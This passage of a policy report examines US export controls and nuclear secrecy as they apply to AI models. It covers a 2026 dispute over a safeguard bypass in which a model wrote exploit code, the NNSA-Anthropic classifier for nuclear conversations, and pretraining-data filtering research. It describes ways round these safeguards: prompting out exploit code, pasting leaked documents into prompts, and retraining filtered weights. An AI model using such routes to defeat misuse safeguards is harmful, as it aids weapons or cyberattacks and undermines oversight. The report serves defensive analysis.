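Rozenshtein reports a much more alarming account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible cause, a report from a single source that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

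By 30 June Anthropic had described the bypass in more detail. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, some much less capable, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic then trained an improved safety classifier, which screens users' requests and the model's answers, to recognise the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The company reported no change to the training corpus and no retraining of the underlying model.

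The 99 per cent figure is the company's own and covers only one technique for getting around the safeguards. But the government's side of the correspondence supports the idea that safeguards were what mattered. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding, in a letter of 26 June, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, from a copy of that letter, that Anthropic had addressed the risks behind the shutdown.

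Officials did not ask what Anthropic had trained the models on or tell it to remove anything in any of these accounts. That may be partly because the dispute was about hacking. A model needs to understand code to help programmers, and much the same understanding lets it find flaws, so there was no small set of documents that was obviously worth deleting. Detailed information about a particular weapon might be easier to separate from ordinary engineering, so the case is weaker evidence of how the department would respond if a model revealed a missile design.

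### What remained after the withdrawal

The Commerce Department ended the dispute without resolving the legal questions. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Once the department lifted the restriction, it could argue that the case was moot.

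The government could also get a similar result without a letter. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If a developer agrees to such a request, there is no order for a court to review.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law didn't go that far. WilmerHale reported in November that the bill still hadn't become law.

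The department nevertheless issued an interim rule on chips on 15 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale calls this a significant exception to the department's earlier advice on cloud services. The rule also allows new "is informed" letters about such exports. It regulates the use of the hardware, so it doesn't settle whether a model's answer is an export.

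The same rule formally removed 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The removal doesn't protect a developer whose weights can reproduce a controlled manual. 4E091 never covered weights for their ability to reproduce controlled material, and the general definitions of technology and technical data still apply.

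## What have nuclear agencies and AI developers built together?

The main thing nuclear agencies and AI developers have built together is a classifier that screens users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for signs of nuclear weapons work. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025. It does not screen training data. OpenAI's main nuclear partnership instead put the company's models on a supercomputer that weapons scientists use.

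### Why a company can't test for nuclear risk alone

Testers can't tell whether a model's nuclear answers are dangerous unless they know which answers are correct. Much of that knowledge is Restricted Data, which a company's own testers don't have. They would also struggle to write good test questions, because a precise question can reveal what the person asking it knows.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit in the safety report for its o1 model. The company used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, which left it less able to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It believed o1, with its safeguards, couldn't meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

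In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) agreed to lead classified and unclassified evaluations of AI models for nuclear and radiological threats, before and after release. It would share classified results only with Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know. A developer's staff would presumably face conditions at least as strict, so a company could submit a model for testing and learn little about why the model failed.

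### From secret tests to a list that Anthropic could use

In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous answers out of it, in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

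The secure setting let weapons experts ask questions that they couldn't type into a public chatbot. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, so outsiders don't know whether either model gave the testers anything useful.

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a safeguard, a classifier that labels conversations in real time. The NNSA listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic staff to see it, and they used it to build the classifier.

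The list avoids part of the secrecy problem because a cleared expert can say that a certain kind of question is worrying without saying which answer is correct. But the NNSA may have had to leave out its best indicators if stating them would have revealed a secret. The list also doesn't follow the legal boundary of Restricted Data, since the classifier should flag a user who is plainly trying to build a bomb even if every answer is unclassified.

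The NNSA had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated these prompts, some harmful and some benign, from a smaller set of examples the agency provided. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

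### What the test numbers show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Anthropic didn't publish the number of prompts in each group, but the three percentages are enough to work out each group's share of the total.

Because the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, all of its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts, and those misses were 3.8 per cent of the whole test. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. (Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true share could be anywhere from about 71 to 75 per cent.)

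FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. For a test of exactly 300, the results would look roughly like this:

| Type of prompt | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 219 | 208 | 11 |
| Benign | 81 | 0 | 81 |

"Zero false positives" means the classifier made no mistakes on about 80 benign prompts, which is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them, so by the usual statistical standard the test can't rule out a false-positive rate that high.

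That uncertainty matters because harmful conversations are far rarer in practice than they were in the test. Anthropic's test results are consistent with a false-positive rate of either 3.6 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten harmful ones. At the higher rate, the classifier would raise 3,600 false alarms while catching nine or ten harmful conversations. At the lower rate, it would raise 100 false alarms, few enough for a small team to read.

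The overall accuracy figure is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that never flagged anything would be 27 per cent accurate on Anthropic's test and more than 99.9 per cent accurate on those 100,010 conversations.

The 94.8 per cent detection rate comes from a larger set of prompts, but they were synthetic. Someone who wants to build a weapon may split his questions across several conversations or pretend to be a student, and prompts written to be clear examples of harm won't capture much of that. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and didn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If they didn't, they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy somewhat. The company did call the testing preliminary.

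### False alarms during news from the Middle East

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were messier than the synthetic ones. Events in the Middle East, presumably the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

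Anthropic resolved these cases with a second step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about enrichment might look suspicious, but many similar questions in the same week as a bombing look like people following the news. The reviews also showed that the real false-positive rate wasn't zero, though Anthropic didn't say how many conversations the classifier had wrongly flagged.

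Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red-teamers hadn't written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic didn't report how many such prompts the classifier caught or missed, and red-teamers' prompts may be more blatant than a careful spy's.

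### What it would take to screen a corpus

A developer couldn't simply run this classifier over its training corpus, because the classifier judges a user's purpose from a conversation, and a web page usually doesn't provide that evidence. A history of the Manhattan Project, a reactor physics paper and an illegally posted weapon design also share a lot of vocabulary. To distinguish them, the NNSA would have to write new indicators based on what a document reveals.

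Somebody would then have to test the new tool on labelled documents. In the conversation test, the agency could check labels on prompts that Anthropic had made up. A corpus consists of real public documents, and the Energy Department's no-comment policy would stop cleared experts from labelling them. Made-up documents would avoid the policy, but realistic ones might contain secrets, and vague ones wouldn't be much use for training the filter.

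The government could instead do the screening on its own computers. On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret and Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services. According to *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, an agency spokesperson told FedScoop that it was the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for this kind of data. A developer could send the nuclear part of its corpus there, and cleared staff could compare it with classified references.

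But the agency would then have to tell the developer what to delete, and a list of dangerous pages would be a guide to nuclear secrets. The agency could pad the list with harmless pages so that nobody could tell why any particular page was on it. The developer would lose some good text, but the secrets would be fairly well protected. The NNSA announced the cloud for its own work, not as a service to developers. That work includes the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science.

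False positives would also remove harmless material from the training data. If a corpus held ten million harmless pages on nuclear subjects, a filter with a 3.6 per cent false-positive rate would delete 360,000 of them, and the model might end up worse at reactor engineering. The pages' authors won't complain, and although a company can review a wrongly flagged conversation and ignore the flag, it is unlikely to review hundreds of thousands of deleted pages.

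### Khlaaf's criticisms

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, criticised the project in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* (2025). She mainly argued that if Claude was never trained on sensitive nuclear material, it had little to reveal, so its failure to reveal anything doesn't show that the NNSA asked the right questions. She thought a classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would fall far short of nuclear safeguarding.

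Anthropic replied that much of its safety work aims to build protections before risks arrive, and that the classifier is an example.

That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that today's models can't design weapons. It doesn't address Khlaaf's point about the tests, which is valid but limited. Red-teaming a model that knows little is weak evidence about a model that knows more, and outsiders can't tell how much Claude knew because Anthropic hasn't published the findings. The point is weaker against the classifier, because the NNSA's indicators drew on its own expertise as well as on Claude's answers, and a weapons expert can recognise a worrying question even if the model answers it badly.

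Part of the disagreement is about the word "safeguards". AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines safeguards in the nuclear field as a system for deterring the spread of weapons through "early detection of the misuse of nuclear material or technology". Anthropic uses the word for its ordinary protections against misuse. Its classifier doesn't do the job of nuclear inspectors, but Anthropic never proposed to replace them.

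Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to such sensitive government information. The NNSA chose what to put in the indicator list, which limits this risk. A filter for training documents might need to rely on more closely held knowledge, so her concern would apply more strongly there.

### Sharing the classifier

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The forum can pass the method on but can't make anyone adopt it. Anthropic describes the project as voluntary, and no law required it.

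An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but Anthropic's announcement describes a blueprint that companies would follow "in partnership with NNSA". Each company would probably want the agency to check its results, and the agency has a limited number of weapons experts with time to do that.

The method also suits only a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because anyone can run the model without the classifier once the developer publishes the weights. A developer of open models that wants to keep nuclear information out of the answers would have to rely more on what the model learns in training, and the NNSA project provides no tool for that.

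### OpenAI and the weapons laboratories

OpenAI's nuclear work mostly helps government scientists use its models. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* an agreement to put o1, or another model from the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. All three laboratories belong to the NNSA's weapons complex.

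The planned uses included nuclear security, which OpenAI described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on safety, and the partners would review uses selectively. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network.

Cleared scientists can give secret information to a model on such a network without any of it reaching the public version. But the arrangement doesn't by itself test what the public version can reveal. OpenAI said it expected to do broader safety work with the laboratories on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It had already worked with Los Alamos to assess biological risks.

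By December 2025 OpenAI had deployed its models on Venado and signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). The memorandum sets up a way to share information and discuss later projects, such as work on fusion energy. The announcement mentions evaluations of how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories, but it doesn't mention anything comparable to the NNSA's classifier for nuclear conversations.

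### Government access before release

The government can also check a model for nuclear risks before its public release if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test their models for national security risks. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to new models, Reuters reported. If the 2024 memorandum still applies, the Energy Department would lead the nuclear part of any such tests.

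The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 adds little on nuclear risk. It calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) notes that the period came down from 90 days. Under the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, based on their "advanced cyber capabilities".

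The framework would therefore not cover a model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking. The order doesn't mention nuclear risk or the Energy Department, though it says "other agencies" may take part as appropriate. It also states that its section on these models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them.

A companion memorandum of 5 June gives the Secretary of Energy a role in working with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this memorandum and warns of gaps in the order's coverage if major developers decline to join or the criteria are narrow. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data. This could let the government ask about weapons text in a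 corpus, but only if the developer volunteers for review.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models by early August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review. Neither the government nor developers have to publish the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Classified nuclear tests raise the same concern, since the NNSA holds the reference answers and judges the model against them.

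### Whether the Pentagon dispute affected the NNSA work

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department named the company a "supply chain risk", but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the label applied only to Pentagon contracts (Reuters, *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

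Even if Amodei was right about the label, the president's order, which gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, applied to the Energy Department and therefore to the NNSA. In early March, an NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The national laboratories had helped to build the classifier, but *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that month that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using Claude.

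The department doesn't appear to have announced what the review decided about the nuclear work. The order alone wouldn't have shut off the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's systems without government staff. Losing the NNSA's help would matter more over time, because the agency could no longer test new Claude models or update its indicators as users changed their methods. It is also debatable whether testing a model for danger counts as "using" it under the order.

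Other agencies didn't treat the order as a complete ban. In June a US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had tested their secure systems with Anthropic's Mythos model (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Later that month parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House chief of staff personally approved an arrangement to supply the NSA. The NNSA might have received similar permission, but the NSA arrangement is weak evidence for that because it reportedly depended on a shortage of chips that could run competing models.

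## Could a developer filter a corpus by legal category?

A developer can't reliably filter a corpus by legal category, because a document's legal status depends heavily on its history, which the text rarely records. The developer can instead filter by hazard, meaning how much a text would help someone build a weapon. Several research groups have done this and reduced what a model knows about a dangerous subject with little loss of its other abilities. But a hazard filter removes many documents that anyone may lawfully have and keeps some that the law restricts.

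### Five documents

Suppose a crawler collects these five documents, all invented:

- a university textbook on toxic chemicals, which public libraries hold
- the notes and dimensions from a contractor's drawing of a small bracket for a stealth fighter, a part on the State Department's list, which an employee posted on a forum
- a government report on a biological weapons programme that ended decades ago, which officials have declassified and released
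- a leaked classified memo about delays in buying a missile
- a hobbyist's essay on his own design for a nuclear weapon, which he worked out from library books

| Document | Likely legal status | Danger | Could a filter tell its status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Free of export control | Moderate, because it explains real chemistry clearly | Often, if the text includes the publisher's details |
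| Drawing | Controlled under the ITAR | Very low | Only if an export warning survived |
| Declassified report | Free | Possibly high | Poorly: an old "SECRET" marking may survive when the release stamp doesn't |
| Leaked memo | Still classified | Low, for building a weapon | Poorly: it may carry the same marking as the declassified report |
| Hobbyist's essay | Arguably Restricted Data | High if the design works, low if it doesn't | No |

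A filter based on legal category would delete the drawing and keep the textbook, which is the reverse of what a developer would want when trying to keep weapons knowledge out of a model.

The report and the memo are harder to tell apart because both look like government secrets. Only the report could help a weapons maker, yet it is lawful to keep, while knowingly keeping the memo could be a crime. If officials declassified the memo, its legal status would change even though its text stayed the same.

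The essay's danger and its legal status both depend on facts the developer doesn't have. A program could easily recognise the essay's subject, but only someone with access to secret designs could say whether it is accurate, and the Energy Department's no-comment policy stops those people from telling the developer.

### Why the text doesn't settle its legal status

To classify the bracket drawing properly, a developer would have to know whether the same information had ever appeared in a library, a patent or a journal, and who would read the drawing. Just Security points out that a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export and one to a Russian in Russia may be banned. A filter gives each document one label, so a cautious developer would have to choose the label that fits the most restricted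 reader.

A developer can't write the government's rules for classified information into a program. Officials decide what is secret by consulting classification guides, and many of these guides are themselves classified because a list of secrets would reveal a lot. The developer could try to train the program on examples instead, but the best examples would be documents that are still classified, which the developer shouldn't have.

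According to Just Security, even an expert with all the relevant facts typically needs hours of analysis to decide whether information is controlled under the ITAR or the EAR.

A few legal clues are easy to search for. The Defense Department puts distribution statements on many technical documents, and one reading "approved for public release" is good evidence that a document is unrestricted. Some contractors add export warnings to their drawings. A developer can also block the web addresses of well-known archives of leaked files. These rules take little effort and are worth using, but they miss any document that has lost its markings.

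### The arithmetic of rare documents

Suppose someone built a good legal classifier anyway and ran it on a corpus of 10 billion documents. Nobody has measured how many documents in such a corpus are controlled, so assume one in a million, or 10,000. Assume also that the classifier detects 95 per cent of them, about the NNSA classifier's rate on made-up conversations, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

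The program would flag 9,500 controlled documents and miss 500. It would also flag about 10 million documents that aren't controlled, so only about one flag in 1,050 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than assumed here. Even if controlled documents were a hundred times as common as I guessed, fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

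Checking the flagged documents by hand is not feasible. At two hours each, 10 million documents would take 10,000 experts about a year of full-time work. Foreign staff could not do any of it without risking a deemed export.

The developer could instead delete everything the program flags. This would remove only 0.1 per cent of the corpus, but the false alarms would mostly be technical writing. If the corpus held 100 million documents on science and engineering, the developer could lose almost a tenth of them. The corpus would also still contain the 500 controlled documents that the program missed.

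### Anthropic's experiment

Filtering by hazard is easier than filtering by legal category because a program can judge hazard, at least roughly, from the text alone. Developers already filter by type of content. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and some personal data, and leaves detection of "individual harms" for later.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had a model write harmful and harmless ones, and they tested several classifiers on these. They then used a small classifier that needed little compute to score every document in the real corpus, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest.

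The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 33.7 per cent and the model trained on filtered text scored 30.8 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the margin over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, prose or code. They described the model's size only as "medium" and didn't publish the share of text they removed.

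This result is modest, partly because the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and computer security but not nuclear weapons, so its scores don't show whether the nuclear part of the filter worked.

The classifier that did best on Chen and colleagues' made-up documents was a large model, too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The filtering failed, since the language model trained on the filtered corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the made-up ones. A developer that invented examples of controlled documents to train a legal filter could easily have the same problem.

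### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of those terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage.

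A weaker version sent documents flagged in the final stage to a second classifier, which cleared some of them, so this version removed only 4.96 per cent. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

WMDP is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

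The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about it. That is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

A filter that deletes one document in twelve is far too crude to follow a legal boundary. Nearly all of the deleted text was presumably lawful, including a lot of ordinary biology. Such a filter still suits a developer that wants to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model and doesn't mind losing harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

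### Results from 2026

Later work tested whether filtering still works as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) removed text on virology, computer security and nuclear physics, along with code in one programming language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

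| Study | Parameters | Share removed | Loss in the removed subject | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 3 to 50 per cent of tokens, in a comparison of thresholds | Largest model near guessing on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | About 1 per cent, for an 800-million-parameter model | Grew with model size | Small |
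| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | 0.11 to 4.8 per cent of entries | Predictions of viral mutations' effects clearly worse in the two largest models | Almost none on non-viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1 billion | 20 per cent of tokens | Worse on medical questions | Little in general knowledge, more in biology |

Rathi and Radford compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. With document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they hid individual tokens instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Hiding tokens would suit the invented textbook, since a developer could hide the dangerous passages and keep the rest.

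They also found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that, when some labels are wrong, filtering removes knowledge less well than a method that confines knowledge of a subject to certain weights during training. These findings are another reason to doubt a legal filter, because legal labels would contain many errors.

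The experiment by Roland and colleagues is the closest to nuclear secrecy, and it shows how much filtering by hazard differs from filtering by legal category, because some of its nuclear physics text came from the Energy Department's public research repository. Their main proposal is to train one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, so a developer could offer nuclear physics only to users it had vetted. But the developer would still have to store the text and train on it, so the rules on handling it would apply as before.

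*Mark, Don't Erase* also favours keeping the text.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a special mark before each hazardous sentence and trains the model to refuse when a question calls for marked material. The paper argues that dangerous and harmless science share too much vocabulary for deletion to separate them, and that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the subject. Rathi and Radford have some evidence against the second claim. After the same refusal training, their model with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one. But medicine is fairly easy to tell from everything else. Their filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, which is closer to the problem of separating dangerous virology from vaccine research.

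### What filtering can't stop

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A user who already has the leaked memo can therefore paste it into a prompt and ask for an explanation, whatever the developer removed from the corpus.

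The same applies to retrieval, in which a model searches the web while answering. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little here, because the user could run the same search. This is more reassuring about danger than about export control. If a model found the bracket drawing on the forum and passed it to a user abroad, the developer might have exported it even after deleting it from the training data.

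In the study, a further safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, stopped it from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

Models can also learn a subject from text that the filter allows. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. *SHRED* (2026) compares the answers in the WMDP benchmark with the collection of hazardous papers that is supposed to contain them. In computer security, only 46.1 per cent of the correct answers shared even one long keyword with the collection. Many of the matches in both computer security and biology were coincidences. Deleting that collection would leave much of the tested knowledge in the corpus.

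Maiwald and colleagues measured something similar in proteins. They took a model trained without viral proteins and trained it further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but only 33 per cent on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so permitted data replaced only some of what the filter had removed.

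Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it on the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance for under $80 of computing time. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to make a filtered model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests aren't comparable because Glarou and Jaggi used a smaller model and measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could answer difficult questions.

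Retraining became about 20 times as expensive when the model was periodically trained to get worse at predicting some of the deleted documents. For weapons text, this would mean keeping the most sensitive documents and using them throughout training, which is awkward if any of them are controlled.

Computing time may not be an attacker's main obstacle. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but good text on weapons is harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, even though they are fairly harmless. They released their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out as a precaution.

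## How far does freedom of speech limit these laws?

The First Amendment strongly protects people who read and publish public technical text, but gives little protection to someone who knowingly helps a foreign arms maker. Courts have not settled how far it protects a model's weights and answers. Export-control rules are especially open to challenge because they require a licence before anyone communicates.

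### Why a licence to publish is suspect

A prior restraint is a rule or court order that stops people from speaking until an official or a judge allows it. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even for some speech that the government could punish afterwards. Prosecutors have to prove their case in court to punish a writer, but a licensing official can silence the writer by refusing an application or not answering it, and the public never learns what the writer would have said.

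In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government had argued that publication would damage national security, but the Court held that the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

### The Justice Department's own doubts

Some of the strongest objections to the ITAR came from inside the government. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told President Carter's science adviser that requiring a licence to share cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* summarises the opinion.

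The office thought the rules might be constitutional if they set more precise standards for granting licences and required the government to seek prompt court approval when it refused one. Neither the ITAR nor the EAR requires the government to seek such approval today.

When the State Department proposed narrower rules, the office reviewed them in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). It considered three situations:

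- An exporter gives technical data to a foreign enterprise under a contract or similar arrangement.
- An exporter uses technical data to promote a sale.
- Someone with no connection to a foreign enterprise shares technical data that a foreigner might take abroad and use to make arms.

The office thought the government could require a licence in the first two situations. For the third, it gave the examples of a university lecturer and an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home. It thought requiring them to get a licence would generally be unconstitutional without special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

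For the first situation, the office relied on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). An American aerospace firm had agreed to help a French company with a tape-wrapping process and went ahead after the State Department refused a licence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ITAR could apply to such a deal but ordered a new trial because the lower court had read the rules too broadly. If the data also had peaceful uses, prosecutors had to show that the firm knew or had reason to know the French company intended a prohibited use.

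*Edler* was a criminal case, but its reasoning also raises doubts about strict civil liability for technical speech. If a general chatbot gave a foreign user information with both peaceful and military uses, the developer could argue that the Constitution bars fines without proof of knowledge.

In another opinion that July, the office reached a similar conclusion about the EAR. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the office thought a licensing system would probably survive only if it applied narrowly to exports likely to cause grave harm. A law that punished people afterwards could cover much more.

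The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) went further, saying that once information is in the public domain, "we cannot conceive of circumstances in which its export ..." The comment concerned information released by a government agency, so it gives weaker support to a developer that scraped a leaked manual. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the State Department's later claim that information needs official approval to become public.

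These opinions don't bind courts, and the State Department has since revised the ITAR. But a developer could quote them if the government tried to require a licence for sharing public text.

### Encryption code

In the 1990s the government controlled the export of encryption software, first under the ITAR and then under the EAR. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that people can read. A District Court in California ruled for him in 1997. In 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that his source code was expression and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

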